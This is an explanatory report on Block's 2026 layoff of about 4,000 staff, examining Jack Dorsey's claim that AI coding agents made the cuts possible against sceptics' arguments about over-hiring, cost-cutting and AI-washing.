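# Block's 2026 layoffs and what AI coding agents have done to software engineering work

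## Block's February 2026 job cuts and the arrival of coding agents

Block, Inc., led by Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, is an American financial technology company that sells payment, banking and lending services to small businesses and consumers. On 26 February 2026 it announced that it would cut its workforce from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000, and Dorsey gave artificial intelligence as the reason. Much of the AI he had in mind writes software, so the announcement became a test case for how many programmers companies in general need once AI can do a good part of the programming.

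### The company and the announcement

Block started in 2009 with Square, which let small shops and cafés take card payments. Square now has more than 30 products, including tills, staffing tools and loans, and in 2025 more than 4.5 million sellers used it to process $250 billion of payments, according to Block's annual report (*Form 10-K*). Cash App began as a phone app for sending money to friends and has since added a debit card, short-term loans, and stock and bitcoin trading. It had 59 million monthly active accounts at the end of 2025. Block also owns Afterpay, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, the music service TIDAL, and a group of bitcoin projects. Nearly all of this is software that handles other people's money and is overseen by financial regulators, which partly affected who kept their jobs.

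Dorsey announced the cut in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*. He wrote that over 4,000 people were "being asked to leave or entering into consultation", the talks that several countries require before an employer can lay people off. Block had 10,205 full-time employees at the end of 2025, including 2,472 outside the United States. Shrinking to just under 6,000 would mean roughly 4,200 departures.

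Block's business was growing when it made the cuts. Its gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 was $2.87 billion, up 24% from a year earlier, and on the day of the cuts it raised its 2026 gross profit forecast to $12.2 billion, up 18% from 2025. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service. Block uses it as its main measure of growth because bitcoin sales inflate its revenue. When a customer buys $100 of bitcoin in Cash App, the whole $100 counts as revenue, even though Block paid almost that much for the bitcoin. In the last quarter of 2025, bitcoin accounted for almost a third of Block's revenue but only about 4% of its gross profit.

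*Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that Block's shares closed at $54.53 just before the announcement and rose to nearly $69 in after-hours trading. They lost some of that gain by the end of the next day, when they were up 16.8%, according to LayoffCheck's job-cut tracker, *Block Layoffs*. The rise is poor evidence about AI, because shareholders had reason to welcome a smaller payroll whatever the reason for the cuts.

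*Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) reports that laid-off employees received 20 weeks of base pay plus a week for each year of service, six months of health cover, $5,000 and their work devices, and that their share awards kept vesting through May. Terms outside the United States could differ.

### Who lost their jobs

Block has not published how many of those people were engineers, how many engineers it had before the cut, or how many it has now. Any calculation of output per engineer at Block, or of how many engineers AI has replaced there, has to be made without those figures.

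The usual public records do not show which kinds of jobs Block cut. American employers must often notify state governments of mass layoffs, and US WARN layoff notices' *Block*, a page that collects those filings, lists two from 26 February, one for 83 people under Arizona and one for 61 remote employees in Colorado. The page gives no job titles, and the two notices cover only 144 of the some 4,200 people laid off. Block has no headquarters and lets most of its staff work from anywhere, which may explain why so few appear in notices that states collect largely by workplace. Block's annual report describes its workforce by country but not by occupation.

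The best official evidence is in Block's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first-quarter report, which splits the $495.3 million spent on severance and related staff costs by department. Product development accounted for $351.4 million, or 71%, general and administrative staff for 20%, and sales and marketing for 9%.

These are shares of cost, and engineers are expensive to lay off because they have high salaries and large share awards. If each departure in product development cost the same as one elsewhere, about 3,000 of the people who left, or 71%, came from product development. If each cost twice as much, the number falls to about 2,300, or 55%. The true number is probably in that range, but it isn't a count of engineers alone, because software companies normally book designers and data scientists under product development too.

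Block's executives have described the same pattern. Owen Jennings, who oversees product, operations and customer support, gave the fullest account in The a16z Show's *What Happens When a Public Company Goes All In on AI* (2026), a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said the cuts were "way larger on the development side". Outbound sales and account management lost very few people, and Block barely cut its compliance staff. When the interviewer pressed him on over-hiring, Jennings cited the heavy losses in development as evidence that this was not an ordinary layoff, so he had a reason to stress them. Still, the severance costs are consistent with his account.

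The widely repeated claim that teams of 14 at Block became teams of three also comes from Jennings. He said only that Block would still build the features it had planned, but that three people might now do the work that once went to a "feature team of 14". He described the typical old team as eight engineers working on servers, four working on the apps that customers see, a product manager and a designer, so only 12 of the 14 were engineers. The podcast's narrator mistakenly described these as teams of 14 engineers. In another example Jennings gave, a team of 15 became a team of four. The new squads have between one and six members and move from product to product, so the ratio can't be applied across the company to calculate a number of jobs. The figure of "more than 40%", which some accounts apply to engineering, is Block's figure for its whole workforce.

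The only figure for the size of engineering before the cut comes from a passing remark in Lenny's Newsletter, which introduced an interview with Block's chief technology officer, Dhanji Prasanna, by crediting him with managing more than 4,000 engineers over two years. Comparing that number with the estimate of 2,300 to 3,000 departures suggests that engineering lost around half its people or more, but this is little better than a guess because the two numbers cover different groups at different dates. TBPN Digest's *Block's 40% mass layoff* (2026) relayed an employee's post that put the engineering cut near 70%, a figure Block has not confirmed.

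Working on AI did not protect people either. Estrada (2026), in *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job*, reported on an employee whom Block had just hired to do that work. Payments Dive reported that Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer and chief operating officer, told analysts at the same time that the company still meant to hire "senior AI engineering talent". Ahuja told Estrada that nobody had set a percentage from the top. Managers drew up their own plans, and had to keep the platforms reliable, maintain control of compliance and risk, and still deliver the products Block had promised.

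### What a programmer does, and what a coding agent does

Writing code is only part of a programmer's job. Someone first has to decide what the software should do, usually by talking with customers, designers and product managers. The programmer then designs the change, working out which parts of the existing code to alter, where to keep the data and what else might break. The programmer writes the code and tests it, often with small programs that run the new code and compare the result with the right answer. A colleague reviews the work. The team releases it to customers, and when it goes wrong someone has to find and fix the fault, sometimes in the middle of the night. At a company of Block's age, most of this happens inside a large codebase, the accumulated code of the company's products, which no one person fully knows.

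AI entered this work through large language models, systems trained to predict text. Because the training text includes a lot of computer code, the models can write and explain code. Programmers first used them as autocomplete. As the programmer types, the model suggests the next line or few lines, which the programmer can accept or ignore. A chatbot can write a whole function or small program at once, but only inside its own window. The programmer has to describe the problem, copy the answer into the codebase, run it, and go back with the error message when it fails.

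A coding agent runs that loop itself. The programmer gives it a task in ordinary language. The agent finds the relevant files in the codebase, edits them, runs the program and its tests, reads the errors, and tries again until the tests pass or it gets stuck. The model may be the same one that powers a chatbot, but the software around it, which engineers call the agent harness, is different. A language model produces only text, so when it writes a request to open a file or run a test, the harness carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model as text. The harness also sets permissions, such as whether the agent may delete files or access the live service, and selects which parts of a large codebase the model sees.

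Block built its own harness, goose, and released it as open-source software. Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Block CTO Dhanji Prasanna* describes it as an agent that "can do work on your computer for you". Block had been developing goose since early 2024, about two years before the layoffs. Jennings said on The a16z Show that the turning point came around the first week of December 2025. Until then, he said, the models had been good at writing code for new projects, and within a couple of weeks it became clear that they could also handle old and complicated codebases. This matters a great deal to an established company because most of its code is old and complicated.

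### One change, from request to release

An invented example shows where each of these jobs falls. A café owner complains that the tip screen on her Square till calculates 20% of the bill including sales tax, and she wants it to use the pre-tax price. A product manager agrees and decides to make this an option that sellers can switch on. That is already a decision about what to build, and somebody had to weigh it against many other requests.

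The engineer who takes the job finds that the codebase calculates tips in three places: on the till, on the printed receipt, and when a customer gets a refund. She changes all three in her own copy of the code and writes a test to check that the screen suggests a tip of $2.00, not $2.20, on a $10 order with $1 of tax. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to add her changes to the shared codebase. It shows every line she has added or removed, with a note explaining why, and the company's computers automatically run all the existing tests on it.

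A second engineer then reviews the pull request and asks what happens when two people split the bill. The first engineer hadn't thought of that, so she fixes the code, the reviewer approves it, and she merges the change into the codebase. The team then releases it, perhaps to a few sellers at first and later to all of them. It counts as a production code change once it alters the software customers use. Block (2026), in its summary of a conference talk by Ahuja, reports engineering output as production code shipped per engineer. By that measure, the tip option and a new lending product might each add to the total, even though they are not worth the same to the company.

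Two days later, tills in Britain start to freeze because menu prices there already include tax and the new code tries to read a separate tax line that does not exist. The engineer on call withdraws the change, the tills recover, and the author writes a corrected version with a test for the British case. A fault like this in the live service is called an incident, and a company's incident rate is how often its production code changes lead to one. At a payments firm, an incident can stop shops from taking money, and Jennings called an outage the worst outcome that a cut of this size could produce. Block similarly warned investors in its annual report that experienced people who left would take their knowledge with them, those who stayed would have more to do, and errors and service interruptions could become more common.

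A coding agent given the same job can find the three places, change them, write the test and open the pull request, perhaps within minutes. The engineer need not wait for it. Jennings described the old routine as working on one pull request at a time, and the new one as switching between 14 agents, each building its own. But a person still chose to offer the option, and the British tills will still freeze unless a person or a piece of software catches the problem during design, testing or review. The central disagreement over Block is how much of that remaining work needs people, and how many people it needs.

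Dorsey argues that a much smaller company with these tools can do more than the old one did, and that most companies will reach the same conclusion within a year. Sceptics, such as The Decoder in *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI*, reply that Block had hired too many people and had structural problems that predate the excitement about AI, and that crediting AI makes ordinary cost-cutting look better. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who wrote about the cuts the next day in his newsletter *Understanding AI*, argues that coding agents are changing programmers' daily work without making programmers obsolete.

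## Block's case: a much smaller company can do more with AI

In Block's shareholder letter, Dorsey wrote that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools "can do more and do it better", and that the tools were improving faster every week. He expected other companies to follow, and wanted Block to get there "honestly and on our own terms". In an email to staff the same day, he wrote that repeated rounds of cuts destroy morale. Ahuja told analysts that Block was acting "from a position of strength". After the layoffs, Dorsey also made a second argument, more about managers than programmers.

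### What changed in December 2025

Most of the evidence that the tools already worked came from Ahuja. In her prepared remarks for Block's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call*, she said that small teams with coding agents were finishing weeks of engineering work in a fraction of the time, and that production code shipped per engineer had risen more than 40% since September. At a Morgan Stanley conference in March, she gave the example of a risk model for a buy-now-pay-later product, which Block says took two days to build instead of a full quarter. One example can't show how often the tools save that much time. On the earnings call, Ahuja also cautioned that some of Block's automation projects were at an early stage, and that the long-term effect would depend on "thoughtful implementation at scale".

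Dorsey's opening remarks on the call repeated the letter almost word for word and gave no date for the change. In Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, a podcast interview from spring 2026, he put the turning point in December 2025, as Jennings did. He said that the models became able to work with old codebases like Block's that month, and that the agent harnesses matured at the same time. He added that invented answers were no longer much of a problem in coding. Block's leaders tried the tools over the holidays. When they came back, Dorsey asked them whether they would build the company the same way if they were starting now, and all of them said no.

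Dorsey said the time from idea to execution was under three weeks, while Ahuja told Estrada that this was "a two-year journey" and not an overnight decision. Both accounts can be true. Block had been developing goose since early 2024, and Hays (2024), in *Jack Dorsey is about to overhaul Block in a reorg*, reported on an internal memo about a large reorganisation that July. But the decision to go from 10,000 people to 6,000 came about two months after a sharp improvement in the tools. Block's case therefore depends heavily on how fast the tools keep improving. A cut that is slightly too deep in February may be about right by the autumn if they keep getting better, but if progress stalls, Block has let go of people it still needs.

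### One deep cut, made early

On the podcast, Dorsey said the alternative was losing 10% or 20% of the staff every year, which he called "soul-crushing". Ahuja told Estrada that Block had weighed one "bold, decisive" restructuring against a series of smaller cuts, each of which would have forced it to rearrange its work again. Fortune (2026) agreed with Dorsey about morale, citing a study by the firm Careerminds, but warned that "big cuts can also be dumb cuts" and gave X, formerly Twitter, as its example.

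The argument for making one deep cut only works if the company doesn't make others. Block had already cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. On 7 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was warning hundreds more employees, up to 10% of its workforce, that they might lose their jobs in annual performance reviews. Less than three weeks before the big cut, Block was making the kind of cut Dorsey said he wanted to avoid.

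Block cut more jobs after its February layoffs. *Twitter Co-Founder Jack Dorsey Said Repeat Layoffs Would Hurt Trust* (Lacy J, 2026) relayed a Business Insider report that on 4 November Block told staff in customer operations, risk operations and a training and content group that it was eliminating their roles. Block has not disclosed how many people this affected, so the new round may be small. The internal message mentioned better tools for routine tasks but did not specifically mention AI.

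The case for acting early is stronger. Dorsey said that he didn't want to make the cuts "with our backs against the wall", because a company in trouble has less to spend on the people who leave and less time to choose who stays. In California Insider's *Block CFO Defends Job Cuts Due to AI Adaptation*, Ahuja similarly says that it is better for a finance chief to move a bit early. But a company that moves too soon loses people who know how its systems work and may not be able to hire them back, whereas waiting too long means paying some salaries it didn't need to pay.

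### How Block arrived at just under 6,000

Dorsey said that he and his team worked out the company's new size by asking how few people they needed to keep the service running all the time, how few to meet all of its regulators' requirements, and how few to deliver the growth Block had promised investors while rebuilding the company around AI. That gave them roughly the final number, and they added a buffer in case they had made mistakes, "which we did". He did not say what the mistakes were.

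These match the three constraints that Ahuja said managers worked under when they drew up their own plans. But Dorsey also said he kept the group involved "very, very tight". Most likely, senior leaders each planned the cuts in their own area, and most of the teams below them knew nothing about it. Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia and a Block board member, said on the podcast that Dorsey sent the directors a detailed note, that parts of the plan changed in response to their comments, and that the board fully supported the result.

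Any company could ask the first two questions before a layoff, with or without AI. An experienced manager can estimate how many people it takes to staff an on-call rota or satisfy a regulator. The third question is much harder because the answer depends on how much an engineer with coding agents can build, which is disputed. The planning suggests that Block took outages and regulation seriously, but it is not separate evidence that AI had made the other jobs unnecessary.

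The questions help explain why the cuts fell most heavily on development and barely affected compliance. Ahuja said another reason was that agents could automate more in development than anywhere else. She told Estrada that Block has no hard cap on its headcount and that she expected it to keep hiring in sales and AI engineering.

### Fewer managers, with AI carrying the information

Dorsey said on the podcast, "I don't think this is a productivity thing." He thinks companies that use AI only to make each employee faster are missing a change in how a company can be organised. In their spring 2026 essay *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Botha argue that management hierarchies exist mainly to move information. They write that one person can manage three to eight others, a limit they trace to the Roman army, where eight soldiers shared a tent and a leader. A large organisation therefore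 needs many layers of managers to pass reports up and decisions down, and each layer slows both. Munis (2026) described the essay as a forecast of the "complete extinction" of middle management.

Dorsey and Botha want AI to do this relaying. Block's staff work remotely, so almost everything they do leaves a record, such as messages, documents, pull requests and recorded meetings. An AI system would read these records and maintain what Dorsey and Botha call the company's "world model", a current picture of what each team is building, what is stuck and where the company is spending its effort. In the invented example of the café owner's tip screen, the engineer might ordinarily learn from her manager that another team is rewriting the refund code that month, but in the planned system she would ask the AI.

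The essay also proposes a model of Block's customers, built from their transactions, which would let software assemble products without a product manager. Dorsey and Botha give the example of a restaurant heading into a slow season. The system predicts the drop in income and offers a short-term loan, with a suitable repayment schedule, before the owner has thought of borrowing. When the software can't meet a need because Block lacks a capability, that capability goes on the list of things to build. This would automate part of deciding what to build, which is usually where a programmer's work starts.

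Three kinds of job would remain. Individual contributors, such as engineers, designers and salespeople, build and run things. A directly responsible individual owns a problem and its outcome, and might spend 90 days on why a certain group of sellers is leaving Square, with the authority to pull in people from several teams. Player-coaches replace traditional managers. They still write code or design products, and they help the people around them improve. Some of the managers' work would therefore pass to other people instead of AI, since the essay assigns priorities to the directly responsible individuals and staff development to the player-coaches.

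Dorsey said in the spring that there were at most about five layers between him and anyone else at Block, and that he wanted two or three by the end of the year. Ideally, he added, all 6,000 employees would report to him. If three layers of managers stood between Dorsey and the rest of a 6,000-person company, and each manager had the same number of direct reports, that number would be eight or nine. This is roughly the old Roman limit, so three layers would hardly need AI. With two layers, the number would be about 18, and something would have to take over a good part of what managers do.

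Dorsey and Botha acknowledge in their essay that other companies have struggled to do without managers. The shoe retailer Zappos abolished management titles and lost many of its staff, the games company Valve found its flat structure hard to extend beyond a few hundred people, and Spotify gradually returned to conventional management as it grew. Brian Halligan, the podcast's host, said that he had abolished organisation charts at his software company, HubSpot, and brought them back after about nine months. Dorsey and Botha reply that these companies had no technology that could do the coordinating. That may be right, but they offer no measurements from Block to show that AI can do it. They write that parts of the new structure "will likely break before they work", and Dorsey called the predictive side of the world models "a research bet". Small companies also need less coordination, and Botha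 said that founders miss having 100 people instead of 500. If Block now makes decisions faster, its size may be as much the reason as its AI.

This organisational argument became more prominent as the year went on. Dorsey's February letter mentioned an "intelligence model" that would orchestrate the company's operations, but it did not mention managers or layers. A week later, Block presented investors with a flatter structure, the three roles and a plan to use AI to reduce its "coordination tax", the effort that goes into keeping people informed and aligned (Quartr, *Block (XYZ) Investor update summary*, 2026). The essay and the podcast followed. In July Block released Buzz, which PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) describes as a workspace that AI agents join as members, with a log of everything they do. In August, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization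 for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reported that Dorsey credited AI with helping Block ship products faster with far fewer people, and thought other businesses could copy the approach. In October Ahuja predicted that AI agents would start to appear on companies' organisation charts (Rogelberg, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*, 2026). By 5 December, *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, was summarising Dorsey's explanation for the 4,000 dismissals as a chain of command that held up information.

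This reason differs from the one in the February letter, and outsiders can't easily check it. Product development accounted for 71% of the severance costs, but Block has not published how many of the people who left were managers.

### Gross profit per employee

When critics suggested that AI was a convenient label for the cuts, Ahuja told them to "look at the data", meaning gross profit per employee. *Why Block's COO is tracking 'gross profit per employee'* (Estrada, 2026) reports that she put the figure at about $500,000 in 2019 and said it barely moved while Block grew to around 13,000 people. It then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its forecast. Dorsey has instead given $500,000 for the whole period from 2019 to 2024. Ahuja's figure for 2024 is more accurate. Block's gross profit that year was about $8.9 billion, and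 All Global News' *Jack Dorsey's Layoff Email* gives a year-end headcount of around 11,300, which works out at nearly $790,000 per employee.

Most of the apparent doubling in output per person, to $2 million, comes from Block having fewer employees.

| | Gross profit | Employees | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $10.36 billion | 10,205 | $1.02 million |
| 2026, forecast with the cut | $12.2 billion | 6,000 | $2.03 million |
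| 2026, forecast without the cut | $12.2 billion | 10,205 | $1.20 million |
| No growth, with the cut | $10.36 billion | 6,000 | $1.73 million |

If Block had kept all its staff and still met the forecast, the figure would have risen by about $180,000. The cut accounts for the other $840,000 or so, or 82% of the increase. Counting the cut first and the growth second lowers the cut's share to 70%. The cut alone could have raised the figure to $1.73 million on the day people left, without any increase in sales.

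A defender of Block could fairly reply that gross profit should keep growing with 41% fewer people, which is impressive. But the evidence for that is the $12.2 billion itself, and dividing it by headcount adds nothing. A cut in product development can also take more than a year to affect gross profit, because sellers keep paying Square's fees, and Cash App customers keep borrowing, through products that engineers built years ago. If Block now has too few engineers, the harm may first appear as products that launch late or never.

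Gross profit per employee was rising before the 2026 layoffs, and part of that rise also came from a shrinking headcount. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, Block's headcount fell by about 10% while gross profit grew 17%, so having fewer employees accounted for roughly two-fifths of that year's increase in gross profit per employee. If Block had still employed 13,000 people in 2025, gross profit per employee would have been about $800,000 instead of $1 million.

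The growth in gross profit came largely from lending. In the last quarter of 2025, Block earned $561 million more gross profit than a year earlier, and $384 million of that, or 68%, came from Financial Solutions, the category that includes Cash App's consumer loans. New lending through Borrow, Cash App's short-term loan product, more than tripled over the same period. Lending can grow quickly without many more staff, but it needs capital and some customers don't repay. Block counts loan losses as an operating expense, so they don't reduce gross profit. A lender that takes more risk can therefore look more productive per employee for a while. AI may have helped Block decide whom to lend to, but gross profit per employee doesn't show how much of the growth came from that help and how much from simply lending more. Estrada also noted that market conditions, new products and cost control all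 affect the ratio.

The timing also weakens the AI explanation. Ahuja said in March 2026 that Block had been using goose internally for about 18 months, or since around September 2024, so most of the rise to $750,000 came too early for goose to have caused it. Dorsey himself said the models could not handle a codebase like Block's until December 2025, near the end of the year that produced the $1 million figure. He also wrote in the February letter that Block's financial results were "just beginning to reflect" its faster product development.

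Block went from about 13,000 people to just over 10,000 in two years while its business kept growing, so it had evidently been able to manage with fewer. Its leaders had some reason to think they could cut further, but the AI tools they were counting on to make up for the next 4,000 job cuts had played little part in that growth.

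## The sceptics' case: over-hiring and cost-cutting under an AI label

Many people who followed Block doubted that AI was the main reason for the cuts. They accused the company of AI-washing, or presenting job cuts made for other reasons as the result of AI. Saying that technology has changed how companies work lets a chief executive appear ahead of everyone else instead of admitting to hiring too many people. On 1 March, Bloomberg Law's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) contrasted genuine fear of AI with "deep cynicism" about companies that exploit it. Small's *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People* (2026) quoted Zachary Gunn, an analyst at Financial Technology Partners, who said the cut had more to do with Block "being bloated for so long" than with AI.

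The technology writer and investor Om Malik (2026) made the fullest version of the argument in *Block & Tackle*, two days after the announcement. He called Dorsey's explanation "narrative substitution", meaning that it replaced an embarrassing story about years of poor management with a better one about AI transformation. Malik argues that Block would have needed to shrink anyway, though he doesn't deny that AI will destroy jobs.

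### Block's growth and its earlier cuts

Block grew from 3,835 employees in 2019 to 12,428 by the end of 2022, according to Malik. He calls this nearly quadrupling, though the 2022 figure is about 3.2 times the 2019 one. Many of the new staff came with Afterpay, which Block bought in January 2022. By autumn 2023 the company had about 13,000 people.

Dorsey then set an "absolute cap" of 12,000 people in his November 2023 shareholder letter, part of Block's *Current Report* (2023). The cap would last until the business had clearly grown faster than the company. "We know the inverse is true today," he wrote. He also said that Block's four business units had created "structural duplication and redundancy". Each unit had its own engineering and product staff, so Square and Cash App could both be paying people to solve the same problem. In July 2024 Dorsey told employees that he would remove these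 divisions and organise the company by profession, with all engineers in one group and all designers in another, as Fortune (2024) reported from an internal memo.

The cuts had started by then. Ahuja told analysts in November 2023 that Block would get below the cap partly by managing performance and partly by centralising teams, according to Payments Dive. Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024. Fortune (2024) reported in November that Dorsey had also closed Cash App in Britain and cancelled its planned expansion abroad. In March 2025 he cut another 931 jobs. He attributed 460 of them to poor performance and 391 to changes in strategy, and the other 80 were managers' posts he removed to flatten the hierarchy. Block also closed most of its 748 open vacancies. Dorsey told staff that none of this was about "replacing folks with AI", according to Benzinga.

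Block's performance reviews in early February 2026 put up to 10% of its staff at risk. *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) described the reviews as part of an overhaul under way since 2024. Later that month Block announced a cut about four times as large and gave AI as the reason. DL News noted that Block had never given that reason for an earlier round.

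This history is the sceptics' best evidence, but it explains a smaller cut than the one Block made. The Decoder cites the headcount cap as a sign that the 2026 cuts had older causes. Yet by the end of 2025 Block was about 1,800 people below the cap. It had also arguably passed Dorsey's test for lifting the cap, since quarterly gross profit rose 51%, from $1.90 billion to $2.87 billion, between the third quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, while the number of employees fell by about a fifth. A sceptic can answer that much of the growth came from lending, which needs few extra staff, so Block could have stayed overstaffed even as gross profit per employee rose.

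The March 2025 denial complicates both sides' arguments. Block had been using goose internally for about six months when its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI was not the reason people were leaving, so the company evidently had other grounds for shrinking. But if Dorsey merely wanted a flattering label, he could have used AI then. Block's shares had already fallen about 32% that year, according to The Independent's *Jack Dorsey’s fintech venture lays off nearly 1,000 employees over email*, yet he told staff that he was "raising the bar" on performance.

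### Dorsey's admission

Within hours of the February announcement, critics on X asked Dorsey whether he was simply correcting his own over-hiring. He replied that Block did over-hire during the pandemic, because he had "incorrectly" built separate company structures for Square and Cash App, but that it had corrected this in mid-2024. He added that blaming the layoffs on over-hiring alone "misses all the complexity", since Block had also moved into lending, banking and instalment payments.

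Malik wrote that this reply discredited the AI story, because Dorsey had admitted a structural mistake while calling the fix an AI transformation. The Decoder read even the remark about complexity as an admission of further bloat. Estrada presents it as part of Dorsey's defence, which seems the more natural reading, since a company that starts a bank needs people to run it and hiring them isn't a mistake. That explains why Block grew, but not why it could suddenly do without 4,200 people.

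Ahuja went further than Dorsey, telling Estrada, "I don't think this is about bloat." She said the aim was to give teams powerful tools so they could work more efficiently. She and Dorsey can both be right only if Block had got rid of its excess staff before 2026.

Block probably had not eliminated all its duplicate jobs. Merging two engineering departments changes whom people report to but doesn't in itself remove jobs. A person familiar with the 2024 reorganisation told Fortune that Dorsey did not mention further layoffs when he announced it. In February 2026, Mascarenhas and Mason still described Block as trying to integrate Cash App with Square. The 2025 cuts must have removed some of the duplicate jobs, but Dorsey's word "corrected" probably describes the change in reporting structure more accurately than the change in staff numbers.

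Some dispute that technology companies had staff to spare. *Is AI the Strategy—or the Scapegoat—Behind Block’s 40% Layoff?* (2026), from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, describes their employees as already working hard with full workloads, and says the real question is how fast and how deep future cuts will be. If Block's employees were that busy, cutting two-fifths of them would leave work undone unless AI or the remaining employees took it on.

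### Costs and the share price

Block also had a financial motive for the layoffs that didn't depend on AI. Investors usually like job cuts, and Block's shares had fallen 40% since early 2025, according to Small, and 72% over five years, according to Malik. When the shares jumped after the announcement, Malik concluded that investors were rewarding the job cuts and had little interest in Dorsey's ideas about AI.

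Dorsey had also promised investors in the 2023 letter that Block would reach the "Rule of 40" in 2026, meaning that its growth rate and its profit margin, both in percentage points, would add up to at least 40. He expected gross profit growth in the mid-teens or better and an adjusted operating margin in the mid-20s. Block made that commitment before it began developing goose. Alongside the 2026 cuts, Block forecast that profit would rise 54% on gross profit growth of only 18%, and a smaller payroll is an obvious way to make profit grow that much faster than gross profit.

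The same letter partly supports Ahuja's claim that the AI plan was two years in the making. Dorsey wrote that Block had exceptional AI talent but had not been using it effectively, and that the first task was to raise engineering productivity across the company. So by late 2023 Block wanted both lower costs and more productive engineers.

To show how much excess cost Block carried, Malik compares it with two other payments companies. In 2025 Block kept about 16 cents of every dollar of gross profit as operating income, which is what remains after running costs. PayPal kept 41 cents and the Dutch company Adyen kept 53. Malik also notes that Block spent $68.1 million on a company party in September 2025, five months before it laid off 4,000 people. He estimates that the money would have paid about 200 employees for a year.

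The comparison shows that Block was expensive to run, but not that it had too many people. Malik's figures imply that Block earned more gross profit per employee than PayPal or Adyen, though the comparison is rough because he uses net revenue for Adyen. His estimate for the party puts the cost of an employee at around $340,000 a year. At that rate, Block's whole workforce would have cost about $3.5 billion, only 40% of its $8.65 billion in operating expenses. The rest includes losses on loans, which layoffs in product development would not reduce.

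Even so, removing 4,200 people at $340,000 each would save about $1.4 billion a year. On 2025's results, that would have raised Block's operating income from 16 cents to about 30 cents per dollar of gross profit, even if no one became more productive. Block therefore had a financial motive for the layoffs, whatever Dorsey believed about AI.

Malik writes that Block's forecast requires each remaining employee to produce 2.6 times as much as in 2025, and calls this hard to swallow. This is a weaker part of the sceptics' case. The figure appears to be the increase in profit per employee, since a 54% rise in profit with 41% fewer people gives 2.6 times as much per person. Cutting payroll can raise profit even if nobody produces more, so the figure doesn't measure each person's output.

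Small cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI was eliminating only 5,000 to 10,000 jobs a month across the United States, and argues that this hardly justifies cuts as large as Block's. But a national estimate is weak evidence about one company, particularly one that makes software and had spent two years building its own coding agent. Malik also cites a January 2026 report by the consultancy Oxford Economics, which found that many layoffs blamed on AI were corrections for over-hiring, and notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the pattern "AI washing". Both are reasons to be suspicious of any company that blames layoffs on AI, but neither is based on an examination of Block's teams.

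### What employees said

Block's employees were better placed than analysts to know whether AI could do their work. Business Insider interviewed seven of them, and none was clear about how Block's transformation would happen, according to Josh Bersin's *Is Block’s Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* (2026). If agents had already taken over the work of thousands of people, some of those seven should have been able to describe it. But seven people are a small sample of 10,000, and they might have missed a change concentrated in other teams.

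Bersin, an analyst who advises human resources departments, suspects that many companies use AI as an excuse for tougher performance management. Some of what Dorsey said fits this. He told employees at a company meeting earlier in February that "a sizable portion of our population have been phoning it in". Malik quotes this remark as evidence that the problem was management. Nearly half of Block's dismissals in March 2025 were also for performance reasons.

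Naoko Takeda, a data scientist, kept her job and then resigned. She wrote on LinkedIn that AI had brought "very limited gains in productivity", according to *Inside Block's major lay-off* in the human resources magazine HRD. Block had offered her a 75% pay rise to stay, or 90% with a one-off bonus. She wrote that she had seen Block "discard half of my peers and double my pay". Gizmodo saw this as a significant flaw in Dorsey's account.

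The pay rise is weak evidence against Block's AI explanation, because Block would have reason to offer it whether or not the tools work well. If AI lets one person do the work of two, other companies will try to hire her, so Block would have reason to pay her more. If AI does very little, Block would still have reason to pay her more, because it has just lost half of her colleagues and needs her to stay. Takeda's statement about productivity bears more directly on the dispute. She is only one person and was angry enough to leave, but she gave up a great deal of money to do so and had no obvious reason to understate what the tools could do.

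Debbie O'Brien gave a more favourable account of the technology, although Block dismissed her. Block had hired O'Brien, an experienced developer relations engineer in Mallorca, only weeks before to help programmers adopt AI agents. Estrada reports that a manager ended a training session she was attending and told everyone to check their email. Colleagues began posting that they had been cut, but O'Brien had received only Dorsey's general memo. She found her termination papers at about half past midnight.

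O'Brien had been working on goose and described her team as "on the bleeding edge". The team had built agents that could write release notes and make videos within minutes, and others that let people order food through ChatGPT using Block's payment system. Much of a developer relations job is explaining new software to programmers, so her team was automating some of the work people like her do. She did not say an agent had replaced her. She compared the layoffs to a "light switch" and thought other companies might soon face the same decision.

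Her recent hiring is weak evidence that Block had no settled plan for a cut this deep when it made her the offer, since companies rarely recruit experienced staff for jobs they expect to abolish within weeks. But Dorsey said he kept the planning group very small, so the people who hired her may not have known of one.

### What "AI caused the cut" can mean

Dorsey's critics and defenders often mean different things when they argue about whether AI caused the layoffs. Morrow notes in *Don’t freak out*, an analysis for CNN, that other companies had cut staff in anticipation of what AI would do later, while Block presented its cuts as the direct result of tools it had already adopted. AI may already have been doing the work of the people who left, or management may have expected it to do so soon. The sceptics favour a third possibility, that Block wanted to cut these jobs anyway and AI made the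 decision easier to announce.

To show that AI was already doing the work, Block would need records from before 26 February, such as tasks that agents had taken over or teams that had shrunk and still kept up. Its published evidence is mainly a rise of more than 40% in production code shipped per engineer since September, along with examples such as the risk model. Taken at face value, a 40% rise means that Block could ship the same amount of code with about 29% fewer engineers. If engineering lost half its people, which is a rough estimate, each remaining engineer would have to ship twice as much. Even a 41% loss, the company-wide figure, would require a rise of about 70%. These calculations also assume that engineers only ship code and that Block wanted no more software than before, although it was promising growth.

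Ahuja acknowledged to Estrada that the remaining employees would take on more work in the near term. There would have been no extra work if agents had already been doing everything the departed employees did. Agents taking over work may explain a good part of the cut, but the published evidence doesn't show that it explains all of it.

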